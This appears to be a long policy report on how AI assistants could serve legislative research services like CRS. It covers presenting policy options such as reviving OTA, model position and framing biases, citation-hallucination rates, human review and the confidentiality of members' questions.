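In 2019 the House passed H.R. 2779, a bill to fund Congress's own operations. It included $6.0 million to revive OTA, which had been without money since the 1990s. The final act left this out. In the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, updated in April 2020, CRS set out what Congress might do about technology assessment, without recommending anything. (Congress could have given the job to CRS, so CRS had an interest in the answer.)

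Suppose an aide had asked an assistant that month whether the next spending bill should include the $6.0 million. The assistant might set the objective as "give Congress reliable analysis of new technologies in time to use it". Someone who was glad to see OTA go could accept that, and existing arrangements might achieve it. The table could look like this, with the options in order of how far they depart from current plans:

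| Option | Extra cost to Congress | What exists already | Time to new studies | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to current plans | None beyond what is planned | 49 analysts on GAO's technology team, with plans for 140 | GAO is already producing them | Whether GAO reaches 140 |
| Pay the National Academies, which are nonprofit and outside government, for more studies | Depends on the number of studies | An established organisation with access to experts | Congress must order each study first | Whether the studies arrive in time for votes |
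| Expand GAO's or CRS's work beyond current plans | Depends on the number of analysts | The same GAO team, and CRS's analysts | After hiring | Whether an office with other duties makes this a priority |
| Revive OTA | $6.0 million in the 2019 bill, later years unknown | The founding law, but no staff | After hiring. The old OTA's full reports took about two years | Whether the old complaints about delay and bias would return |

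The Congressional Research Service described its last option as taking no action and relying on current sources of information. But GAO planned to nearly triple its technology team of 49 analysts whatever Congress did about OTA. The status quo row should show where current plans lead, because a reader who assumes the team will stay at 49 will underrate that option.

Two cells in the cost column have no figure, which makes the table look unfinished. A model asked to fill in a grid may invent a number. The assistant should leave those cells without a figure, say what the cost depends on, and offer to work it out if the aide can say how many studies or analysts the member has in mind.

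Below the table, the assistant should list what it left out. Here the list would include universities, changes to OTA's founding law, and a proposal from the National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the question at Congress's request. The Academy recommended strengthening CRS and GAO and creating an office for a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress was already building up GAO. An aide who heard only the recommendation would reasonably assume the Academy had considered reviving OTA and rejected the idea.

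### How to tilt the table without a false statement

Changing the objective has the largest effect on how the options rank, even if every cell in the table stays the same. If the objective becomes "restore a dedicated technology office for Congress", reviving OTA is the only option that qualifies. If it becomes "avoid paying twice for the same analysis", reviving OTA starts in last place, because its critics' main argument in the 1990s was that it duplicated others' work.

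The dimensions used to compare the options matter almost as much. A column for past output would make reviving OTA look like the obvious choice, because the old OTA published about 24 full reports in a typical year, while GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, or less than one a year. A column for analysts already in place would favour GAO, which had 49 while OTA had none. Both columns would be accurate, but neither would show what the money would buy. The old OTA had about 130 analysts, and $6.0 million divided among 130 people is about $46,000 each, before rent or any other cost. The bill would have paid for a much smaller office, so the old OTA's output is a poor guide to what the new one would produce.

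The order of the options also influences the reader, though more subtly. If the bill's proposal comes first, the other rows read like reasons for hesitation. If current plans come first, as above, they become the standard for judging everything else, and a supporter of OTA could fairly complain that the table leaves the actual bill until last. No order is neutral, but the assistant can at least choose a rule before it knows the results, use the same rule for every bill, and print it above the table.

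How the assistant labels the status quo matters too, because people tend to prefer whichever option they are told is the status quo. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave choices to 486 students and found a pronounced preference for the status quo. A later replication found the same preference in three of four scenarios, one of which was about allocating a budget. In 2020, "take no action" and "continue GAO's expansion" described the same policy, but the first phrase might weaken this preference by sounding negligent, and the second might strengthen it.

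### What models do with lists

The order of options also affects models' choices, sometimes extremely. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), listing a product first raised GPT-4.1 Nano's preference for it by 90 percentage points and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 35. For people the effect was about four points, too small to distinguish from chance. These models were small and are now old, but the problem persists. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), shopping agents chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when they had little other information to guide the choice.

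*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one very small model's score fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer in multiple-choice questions was moved from A to B. Larger models' scores changed much less, and asking models to think step by step helped almost all of them. *GYROval* (2026) warns that such prompting does not eliminate position bias, though it may still reduce it. It also cites earlier experiments in which removing the letters A, B, C and D made models considerably more consistent. An assistant can easily apply this finding by calling an option "revive OTA" instead of "Option D".

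The order of options seems to matter most when they are otherwise hard to tell apart. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found this when models chose between software tools. Given two neutral descriptions, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek picked the first tool 80% to 97% of the time, while Claude picked it 21% of the time. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested models that answered without reasoning first, and found that order mostly decided among the few options a model already ranked highest. This suggests that order works as a tie-breaker. If so, a model's choice would be most arbitrary when it is given a bare list of the kind that OTA's reviewers criticised, and better analysis of each option would partly reduce the effect of order.

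Models favour early options more as the list gets longer, according to *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026). If the same model both invents and compares the options, it may also favour the ones it thought of first. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) raises this possibility and reports that harmless changes to a prompt can strengthen or weaken such biases. It would be safer to generate the list in one step, then shuffle it and have the model compare the options in a fresh session.

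Wording can change an assistant's advice even when the numbers stay the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models high-stakes decisions and expressed the same probability either as a chance of gain or as a chance of loss. The category of advice changed in 32.4% of cases. Usually the model became more or less unsure, and direct reversals were less common. Converting the probabilities to a standard format reduced the problem substantially. For a bill, the assistant could always state both outcomes, such as "about 90 of 100 towns would keep their grant and 10 would lose it".

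*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect. It gave 82 models a voting puzzle in two logically equivalent versions, and the share of responses choosing the same option was 4.3% in one version and 68.8% in the other. But one version stressed the risk to the individual and the other stressed cooperation, so the experiment was close to a worst case. A table of policy options should produce smaller effects.

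The evidence that models prefer inaction is weaker. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, but that study used only 13 pairs of moral dilemmas. If the result applies to legislation, the model's error would reinforce the reader's own preference for the status quo. A reviewer should check that the row for current plans lists harms as carefully as the rows for change.

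The order of the options can also influence the aide, who reads the list from the top. In an experiment with a list of titles, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people favoured early positions far more than most models did. That seems to conflict with the four-point effect in the shopping study, though skimming a list is different from comparing a few products. The assistant could show each reader a different order, but two aides discussing "the third option" would then mean different ones. A fixed ordering rule, printed above a short table, is more practical.

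The assistant can still vary the order of the options while preparing the comparison. With four options, it can run the comparison four times, rotating the list so that each option appears once in each position. If an assessment changes from run to run, the assistant should mark that cell as uncertain or send it to an analyst. *CCD-Bench* (2025) balanced positions in this way for ten answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas and found the remaining order effects negligible by its statistical measure. But for some kinds of answer, more than 15% of models' choices still fell on the first position, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

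### When to name a best option

A list of policy options can hide its author's judgement even if it doesn't rank them. The author has already chosen the objective, the options and the columns used to compare them, and those choices may have settled most of the outcome. A participant in OTA's 1993 workshop observed that analysts make value choices at every step. Stating the objective, the ordering rule and the omissions doesn't remove those choices, but it lets an aide dispute them.

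A list of options with no recommendation can also waste expertise. An analyst who has spent months on a subject often knows that two of the five options are hopeless, but if the list doesn't say so, an aide with an hour to spare has to work it out again. Many of the congressional staff who spoke to OTA thought that when the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one option for a specified goal, OTA owed it to Congress to say so. Most also warned that any recommendation would be risky for OTA, and several thought it should never make one. One argued that Congress answers for its decisions and OTA did not. That argument applies even more strongly to an assistant, but it is an argument against choosing the goal. If the member has chosen the goal, an assistant can say which option best serves it and still leave the decision to the member, who answers for it.

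GAO is stricter. Under its handbook, policy options do not endorse a particular course of action, and teams do not produce a single overall ranking. An assistant that named a best option would break the first rule but could still follow the second. An overall ranking requires value judgements about how to weigh different criteria, such as how much money a year's delay is worth. Ranking options by cost alone, or by speed alone, requires only estimates.

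The assistant should name a best option when the member, the committee or the bill has stated a goal specific enough to check, and one option meets it better than every serious alternative, including current plans. The advantage should be larger than the uncertainty in the estimates and should hold under reasonable changes in the assumptions. A report on nuclear power in OTA's sample compared three strategies under four possible futures, which differed in how fast demand for electricity grew and how well the industry solved its problems. If the best option depends on the future, the assistant should say which option is best in each. If an AI model compared the options, the result should also stay the same when the options are reordered or the wording changes.

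Evidence that supports one conclusion may not support a stronger one. The reviewers praised an OTA report on hazardous materials for its well-supported recommendations, one of which called a national strategy for training local emergency crews "an urgent priority". Data from fire chiefs and the federal emergency agency could show that crews lacked training, and perhaps that training would reduce harm from spills. But calling the strategy an urgent priority ranks it above other uses of the same money, and those data cannot support that ranking.

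A model's unexplained ranking deserves even less trust. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models rank people who needed help with homelessness. The rankings had little or even negative correlation with the official scoring systems, and matched none of the established principles for deciding who should come first. Newer models may do better, but when any model is simply asked to order the options, the reader can't see how much weight each factor received. The assistant should derive any ranking from the stated goal and the figures in the table, so that an aide can check it by hand.

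When an aide has not stated a goal, the assistant can show which options fit each of several possible goals. OTA did this well in *Critical Connections*, a report on communications technology with more than 50 policy options. It identified which options suited a lawmaker who saw communications as a market good, as a source of economic growth, or as a basic service for society.

The assistant might write to the aide asking about the $6.0 million: "If your boss mainly wants more studies soon, reviving OTA is probably the slowest way to get them, because it has no staff. I can't tell you which of the other options is fastest. If your boss wants an office that does nothing but technology assessment, reviving OTA is the only option that provides one, though $6.0 million would not rebuild it at its old size. I found no good evidence on which option would give Congress the most reliable studies."

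## How should the assistant show its sources, and who should check them?

The assistant should link each factual claim to the exact passage behind it, show which version of the document it used, and say when it has found nothing. Software can easily check whether a source exists, but checking whether the source supports the claim is harder. A named analyst should do that second check for anything a research service publishes.

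### What the old rules prevent

The Congressional Research Service last updated its public page on research standards in 2012, before people used language models to draft memos. Its rules and those of the House of Commons Library still guard against most of the mistakes models make.

| Rule | Service | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Use primary sources where possible | CRS | Repeating someone else's misreading of a law or study |
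| Double-check every statement of fact | CRS | Copying errors, such as a figure from the wrong year |
| Explain and justify important assumptions | CRS | Readers taking a forecast for a fact |
| Recheck odd-looking data | CRS | Reporting a typing error in a dataset as a discovery |
| Document and vet every source | CRS | Claims that nobody can trace, or that rest on a bad source |
| Have colleagues review the draft | Both | Mistakes that the author can't see |
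| Change the date when the content changes significantly | Commons Library | Readers relying on an old briefing without knowing it |
| Correct factual errors | Commons Library | One mistake spreading through years of speeches |

The rule about dates needs the most adapting. The Library keeps a briefing's publication date when it fixes only a typo or a broken link, so MPs know from a new date that the substance has changed. An assistant writes a fresh answer every time, so the answer always carries today's date, even if it describes a law that Parliament repealed last year. The useful dates are therefore those of the documents the answer is based on.

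The services also never needed a rule that authors must open a source before citing it, because analysts collect citations as they read. A model, however, can produce a citation to a document that does not exist.

### From question to cited answer

*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, a paper on auditing Greek legislation, describes a typical system with retrieval. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) lets people ask questions about Greek laws, and it works roughly like this:

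1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the passages with the most similar numbers, six by default.
3. It gives the model up to 4,000 characters of these passages, with an instruction to answer only from them.
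4. The model writes the answer. In an assistant that cites its sources, the model also marks which passage supports which sentence, and software turns the marks into links.

The paper's claim that the instruction in step 3 prevents hallucination is too optimistic, because a model can still misread a passage or go beyond it. The passages are also short. Six passages in 4,000 characters average about 670 characters, or roughly 100 words, so the model may never receive an exception that appears two pages later in the same law.

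The invented bill from earlier cuts small towns' share of the cost of an evacuation tower from 25% to 10%. If an aide asks the assistant what a small town would pay under the bill, the search may fetch the rules for earthquake shelters by mistake, because they use nearly the same words.

It may also fetch the wrong version. If a committee changes the 10% to 15% and nothing else, a search based on meaning has no basis for ranking the newer version of the bill first. For statutes, *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested a sensible remedy, in which the software takes the relevant date from the question and removes every version that was not valid on that date before searching. An assistant for a legislature could do the same with bills, using the latest version unless the aide asks for another.

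Outdated law can be a problem for AI assistants even years after the law changes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on Indian contract law. The assistants answered 80% to 100% of questions correctly on long-established principles, but only 70%, 60% and 50% on a set covering a 2018 amendment and related developments. The amendment was already eight years old. That set had only ten questions, too few to rank the products.

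An assistant writing about a bill can also make the mistake of describing a proposal as if it were already law. For example, "Small towns pay 15%" is false until the bill passes. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a system that helps citizens discuss rules for AI, has a model check each claim against only the evidence attached to it, and tells the model to reject any claim that presents a suggested change as current law.

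The assistant may find the right section of the right bill and still misuse it, for example by overlooking that the 15% applies only to construction and that the town must pay for all of the design. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable, because the source must also support the claim for the right date and jurisdiction. Finally, the model may cite a section that does not exist, which is the most embarrassing failure and the easiest to catch. Software can compare every citation with the list of documents the search fetched.

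When an assistant writes a long report, one model plans, several others read and take notes, and another writes the report from the notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), people checked the sentences of such reports against the plan, the notes and a list of sources, without opening the original pages. That makes sense for finding which model introduced a mistake, but a sentence can match a note that misreads the source. The links an aide sees should therefore lead to the original document.

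### How often cited answers are wrong

Published error rates range from about 1% to over 80%, mostly because researchers count different things. The broadest count comes from the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, published by AIB, an association of broadcasters, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Broadcasters may be strict judges because they compete with these products for an audience, and the products have changed since. Still, the findings are relevant to legislatures because aides ask similar questions, such as what happened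 in yesterday's vote.

Specialist legal tools have better documents to search, but they still make mistakes. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an evaluation of commercial legal research tools that used retrieval, some of which were advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

The rate of purely invented citations is lower, but it has not fallen steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. About 25% of the case citations from early models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and its successors may do better. Newer models in the study also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones,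 which take longer to check.

Web links have similar problems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited. Between 3% and 13% led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The system that cited the most addresses, 113 per question, also had the highest rate of invented ones, so a long list of references doesn't show that an answer was carefully sourced.

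Dead links are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave models a small program that tests each address, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of dead links fell from 6.1% to 0.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

No link checker will find a real source that does not support the claim, and this happens a lot. One public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. (These are the cases that courts noticed, so they don't give an error rate.)

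### When the right source is missing

Demir also tested what models do when the search has missed the right source. Each question showed an excerpt from a US court opinion and asked which of several rulings the court was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a ruling anyway in 38% to 86% of those questions.

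The six models were mostly cheap ones on low reasoning settings, and stronger models would probably do better. On the other hand, the test listed "none of these" as an option, whereas staffers seldom tell the assistant that it can give up.

Demir cut wrong citations from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4% by accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if another model independently chose the same one. This cost about 1% more, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Both error rates are higher than a real service should expect, because nearly a third of the questions had no correct ruling to cite.

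How much checking is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong citation is. When a wrong citation is counted as ten times as bad as an unnecessary check, the best policy for most of the model pairs Demir tested was to send more than half of the questions to a person. A legislature might accept that for published reports, but is unlikely to accept it for simple questions from staff, such as when a committee meets.

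### The Romanian test

The most direct test on legislation comes from Romania. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 real law proposals and asked them to write each proposal's most likely explanatory memorandum, the official document that sets out the reasons for it. Each model did this five times per proposal, for a total of 450 outputs. Another language model scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the official memoranda.

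Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Scores also varied by type of proposal. Routine proposals, which implemented EU directives or amended procedures, averaged 4.53, but a proposal to set aside money for a particular religious institution got 3.93. Memoranda for EU directives follow a familiar template, whereas the reasons for an unusual proposal depend on local politics. The models instead gave general reasons that sounded plausible but had no basis in the official memorandum.

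This doesn't show that the models would mislead an aide who gave them the memorandum. The models had only a description of the legal changes and instructions to guess. The official memorandum is also an imperfect standard, because sponsors don't always write down their real reasons, and a model that guessed those reasons correctly would have lost marks.

The judge never gave a score below 3.0, so the gap of 0.6 between routine and unusual proposals is larger than it looks. The judge also tended to give longer answers higher scores, and the top three models wrote roughly twice as much as the others, which may explain part of their lead. The gap between routine and unusual proposals is more convincing than that lead, because both groups of models did worse on mostly the same proposals. But there were only 15 proposals, so few can have been unusual.

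Claude Haiku's results suggest how such errors get past a reader. It scored 4.45 for covering the official arguments but only 4.09 for getting the facts right. Lucau and Voicu explain that it found the right types of argument but supported them with invented article numbers or incorrect dates. A staffer who skims the memo sees the arguments they expected and has little reason to check the article numbers. When an aide asks why someone introduced a bill, the assistant should quote the sponsor or say that it found no stated reason.

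### Invented studies in government documents

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new funding rules for programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. The rules required grantees to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), HHS defended the requirement with seven footnotes. Two cited articles that do not exist. Three others named real authors but the wrong journals. Lawyers for the programmes tracked down the articles that HHS might have meant and found that these did not support the claims either. One, cited on how adolescents make decisions, was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners.

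Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", though that does not prove that HHS used AI. In August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) temporarily blocked much of the new policy. The invented studies were one reason. Another was that the law reserves most of the money for programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and HHS admitted in its own notice that there were almost no standards for teaching body literacy in the country. The footnotes appeared where evidence was missing, which is also where a model is most likely to invent something.

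The year before, the White House had published its HHS-led "MAHA Report" on children's health, with 522 footnotes. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least 21 dead links in the first version, and that several of the cited studies did not exist. Someone could have found the dead links in an afternoon by clicking every link.

Paying for the work doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reported that the consulting firm had given a Canadian province a health report that cited several fake studies under real researchers' names. A reviewer who knows the field may recognise those names and accept the citations without checking that the studies exist. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases of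 AI-generated text or citations in official or nearly official documents.

Whatever review HHS carried out missed errors that opposing lawyers found by looking up each reference. A search for the titles would have exposed the two invented articles. The other three articles were real, so someone had to read them and compare them with the sentences that cited them.

### How well do people catch the errors?

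Most guidance on AI in government relies on human review. First Branch Forecast recommends that CRS's experts review and refine AI answers, and that a person stay involved in any analysis. But it also says congressional staff work under tremendous time pressure, and there is little evidence on how many errors people catch in those conditions. Lucau and Voicu suggest an experiment with legislative staffers but did not run one.

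The courts offer indirect but discouraging evidence. Lawyers have strong reasons to check their citations, since judges can fine them for false ones, yet 1,264 of the 2,203 matters on the tracker date from 2026. More people use AI each year, and many of those who file court papers have no lawyer, so the total does not show that lawyers are getting more careless. But Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which attorneys said they had not had time to check.

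People also missed errors before AI. Liu and colleagues built an AI checker and ran it on excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022. It found more than ten citation mistakes the lawyers had made.

AI checkers can therefore help, but they are not good enough to work alone. The researchers planted errors in the excerpts, and their checker, using GPT-5, found 84.4% of them. It caught 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Only about four in ten of its warnings were right. That share would be lower in a careful memo, where far fewer citations are wrong, and a busy analyst might start ignoring the warnings. Claude Opus 4.8, with a different set of tools, found only 62.8% of the errors, but about three-quarters of its warnings were right.

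Layers of review work well only if the reviewers look for different things. If three reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, about 6% get through (0.4³). If all three read for style and assume somebody else has opened the sources, every well-written error gets through. A service should give one reviewer the job of opening the sources.

The assistant can make checking much faster by showing the source passage beside each claim. If a memo has 30 claims and the reviewer needs five minutes to find each passage in a long PDF, checking takes two and a half hours, and a reviewer near a deadline will probably skip it. With the passages already shown, it might take half an hour. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating hallucinations as inevitable and pointing reviewers to unsupported claims and omissions. Omissions need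 special attention because a reviewer who checks only the cited passages can miss what the assistant left out.

A service could also test its reviewers by planting known errors in some AI drafts and counting how many they find under normal deadlines. It would remove any planted errors they missed before anyone outside sees the draft. If reviewers catch 90% on a quiet day but 40% in the last week before a recess, the service would have reason to publish less during that week.

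### What an answer should show

Here is how the assistant might answer the aide's question about evacuation towers. All the details are invented.

| Claim | Passage (linked) | Version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small towns pay 25% of the construction cost. | The act, section 12(b) | In force today | Text of the law |
| The bill would cut this to 15%. | The bill, section 2 | As amended in committee. The first version had 10%. | Text of the bill |
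| More small towns would apply. | Agency evaluation, page 14 | Published in 2023 | One study of a similar grant |
| How many towns have applied and failed | Not found in the agency's reports, CRS reports or GAO reports | – | None |

Links should open the document at the right passage and highlight it, since a link to just the start of a 300-page act helps little. Before the aide sees a quotation from the assistant, software should confirm that the exact words appear in the source.

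The assistant should show "not found" as visibly as any other result and list the places it searched beside it, because a failed search does not prove that something doesn't exist. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 132 correct citations were missing from the free database that the checkers used, and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged about two-thirds of them as false.

The labels in the last column should describe the evidence, not the model's confidence. An aide who reads "one study of a similar grant" can judge how easily an opponent could attack the claim, but can't judge that from "medium confidence". A small fixed set of labels would be enough, such as the text of a law, an official statistic, several studies that agree, one study, and a claim by an interested party. An analyst should check the labels on a sample of answers, because a model can mislabel a lobby group's report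 as easily as it can misquote one.

### Disclosure and responsibility

Readers also need to know what the AI did. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes that disclosure should grow with the AI's role, from a brief note if it only polished the language to a full account if it contributed to the substance. It also proposes that a specific person be accountable for each decision that a model contributed to.

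Their own disclosure is a good example. It says that a model helped to collect and synthesise sources, critiqued parts of the text, drafted the summary table and helped with the final editing. It also says that all the facts and sources were verified, but it falls slightly short of their own standard because it doesn't say which of the three authors verified them. The House of Commons Library discloses less, because its general statement on AI doesn't identify which briefings involved it.

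Anything a research service publishes should carry a short note, such as "An AI model drafted sections 2 and 3. Jane Smith checked all 41 sources on 3 December." The named analyst needs enough time to check the sources and the authority to stop publication, because otherwise naming someone only assigns blame.

No service could check every private answer this way, so for these the assistant should run the automatic checks and tell the aide that no person has reviewed the result. That warning should stay with the text when someone copies it into an email or a speech. An aide who plans to use a claim in public should open the source passage first. The head of the service should be accountable for the assistant's overall error rate and publish it.

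An assistant's private answers are harder to correct than published briefings. The Commons Library can correct a briefing on its website, and everyone who opens it afterwards sees the new version. An assistant may have given the same wrong figure to 40 offices in separate conversations. To correct it, the service needs a record of which answers relied on which passages, and a way to send each office the correction without revealing who else asked.

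## What must be kept confidential, and from whom?

To correct an assistant's mistakes, a service has to know what the assistant told each office, but any record of the answers also reveals the questions. A leaked question can hurt a member more than a leaked answer. The service should therefore keep secret which office asked what, even from most of its own staff, and hide the office's identity as far as possible in the records it keeps for catching errors.

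### Why the question is the secret

Suppose a member's party leaders have promised a coastal town a seawall, and the member privately doubts that it will work. An aide asks a research service whether evacuation towers would save more lives for the same money. The member reads the answer, decides that the seawall is fine and votes for it. If the question had leaked before the vote, the member would have had to defend a position they never took, and the aide would have hesitated to ask another question.

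A CRS policy that took effect on September 22, 2015, calls confidentiality a "fundamental core value", in a clause quoted by the legal research blog beSpacific. Staff may never acknowledge to another office, an official or the press that CRS did work for a particular member or committee. The rule applies even when an agency demands the lawmaker's name before supplying data, so confidentiality comes first even if the evidence is weaker as a result. Government Executive's *Leaked CRS Memo Rekindles Debate on Protecting Lawmaker Confidentiality* reported that the director, Mary Mazanec, told staff never to give the name without the client's express permission.

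Even after a member publishes a CRS memo, CRS staff may not give copies to other offices. If another office asks about the subject, the analyst has to prepare a new response that neither confirms nor denies that CRS wrote the published memo. Aftergood found this rule absurd because it makes confidentiality an end in itself.

Aftergood is mostly right. Once a member has published a memo, there is little left to protect, and the rule stops CRS from telling anyone if the member misquotes it. The rule's one defence is that if CRS confirmed some memos, people could draw conclusions from its silence about others.

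This would happen more often with an assistant, because anyone can quickly fake a screenshot of its answer. An office that quotes the assistant in public should let the service check the quotation against the office's own copy and announce whether it is accurate. If the office refuses, colleagues can consider that when deciding whether to trust the quotation.

### Public reports, private memoranda

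CRS reports are written for Congress as a whole, so they don't reveal who wanted them. Even so, for decades CRS left it to members to release them. *CRS Director Defends Access Restrictions* (Aftergood, 2007) reports two reasons that the director at the time, Daniel Mulhollan, gave for this in a memorandum that year. Publishing directly might put CRS between members and their constituents. It might also lead courts to stop seeing CRS as "adjunct staff" of Congress, which could weaken its legal protection.

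In August 2015, a group of organisations asked Congress to make CRS reports public, in a letter that the R Street Institute has posted. Former CRS employees with more than 500 years of combined service made the same request that October. Their letter, reproduced by beSpacific, distinguished the reports, which they considered non-confidential, from memoranda written for one office, which they wanted to keep private. Congress made the same distinction in a 2018 law, so anyone can now read the reports, but a memorandum stays private unless the office releases it.

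An assistant can follow the same division. The service could publish a general explanation of how grants for evacuation towers work, and let the assistant use it for every office. But the service should never publish an explainer in response to a single request. If an explainer on alternatives to the Port Harris seawall appeared two days after the aide's question, the party leaders could guess who had asked. The service should pick its topics from the legislative calendar, or wait until many offices have asked.

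### What the law protects

The US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone from questioning members outside Congress about what they say in its debates. The Supreme Court has extended the protection to other legislative acts, and to aides who perform them for a member. CRS relies on courts treating its analysts like those aides, which explains Mulhollan's worry. The Senate has also defended CRS's confidentiality, resisting a Federal Trade Commission subpoena for CRS documents. However, federal appeals courts disagree on whether the clause lets Congress withhold documents or only stops others from using them against a member.

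A federal regulation in the eCFR, *Policy on presentation of testimony and production of documents*, also bars Library of Congress employees from handing over records in a legal proceeding without authorisation. When the records concern CRS's work for Congress, the CRS director decides whether to authorise their release, weighing the interests of Congress, the Speech or Debate Clause, the public interest and the cost of employees' time.

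That regulation binds the Library's employees, not an AI company. If the company keeps a copy of the aide's question, a litigant can demand it from the company, and the CRS director may never hear about it. Users also can't count on a company's usual deletion schedule. In 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. A legislature's contract should require the company to report any demand before complying, so that the legislature can object. But a court can forbid the company to give that warning, so it is safer if the company has nothing to hand over.

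### One request, from keyboard to log

Suppose the aide instead asks an assistant, "The Port Harris seawall won't work. How could we move the money to evacuation towers before the leadership announces it?" The assistant uses retrieval and a company's model, so the text goes to more places than the aide probably realises.

| Place | What is there | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Office device | The whole conversation, perhaps also in a synced history | Colleagues in the office, the chamber's technical staff, a thief or hacker |
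| Chamber network | Usually the time, destination and size. The text too, if the chamber decrypts traffic to inspect it | Network administrators, party leaders who put pressure on them, an intruder |
| The assistant's own server | The question, the login and the retrieved documents | The service's staff, other offices if the access controls fail, a court, an intruder |
| Outside searches | The search terms | The search company, or an executive agency if the assistant queries its database |
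| Provider's servers | The question and documents, while the model works on them | The provider and its cloud host, or an intruder |
| Logs | Whatever the service or the provider saved | Anyone with access to the server, plus courts, investigators and intruders for as long as the log exists |
| Training data | The text, if the provider reuses it | The provider, and possibly users of a later model |

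Encryption protects the text on its way to the provider, but an ordinary model has to process it in readable form. Removing the aide's name doesn't help much either. Port Harris has one House member and two senators, so the words "Port Harris seawall" narrow the search to three offices.

An assistant's searches are an easily overlooked risk to confidentiality. An agency that can't get a lawmaker's name from CRS might learn nearly as much from a query about the seawall sent from a congressional address. An assistant should search its own copy of public documents where it can, and ask the aide before sending specific terms anywhere else.

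Party leaders have no obvious access to any of these places, but the officials who run them may owe their jobs to the majority. The Senate Sergeant at Arms is responsible for cybersecurity and supplies offices with risk-assessed technology, according to *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (2026). The full Senate elects the Sergeant at Arms, so in practice the majority chooses. A minority office would reasonably want a written rule barring administrators from reading its requests without its consent, and a record of every time someone reads them.

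The executive branch could also gain access by hosting the assistant. The tools the House was evaluating in September 2025 included USAi, which the General Services Administration, an executive agency, runs. A congressional office using such a platform might be sending its questions about the executive branch to that branch's own servers.

### What the House and Senate allow

Both chambers began by assuming that anything typed into a chatbot might become public. Early House guidance, reprinted in the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation's *Unleashing Efficiency*, told staff to treat pasted text as a public release, since a tool might later repeat parts of a draft bill to the public. A model is much more likely to repeat text that it saw many times in training than a single draft, but an office can't retrieve a draft once a company has trained on it. In June 2023 the House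 banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed limited use of the paid one.

In March 2024 the House blocked Microsoft Copilot on all its Windows devices because the tool might leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved, Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. The block applied to the commercial version, and administrators said they would evaluate the government version when it came out. That September the House announced a general AI policy that stressed data privacy, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024).

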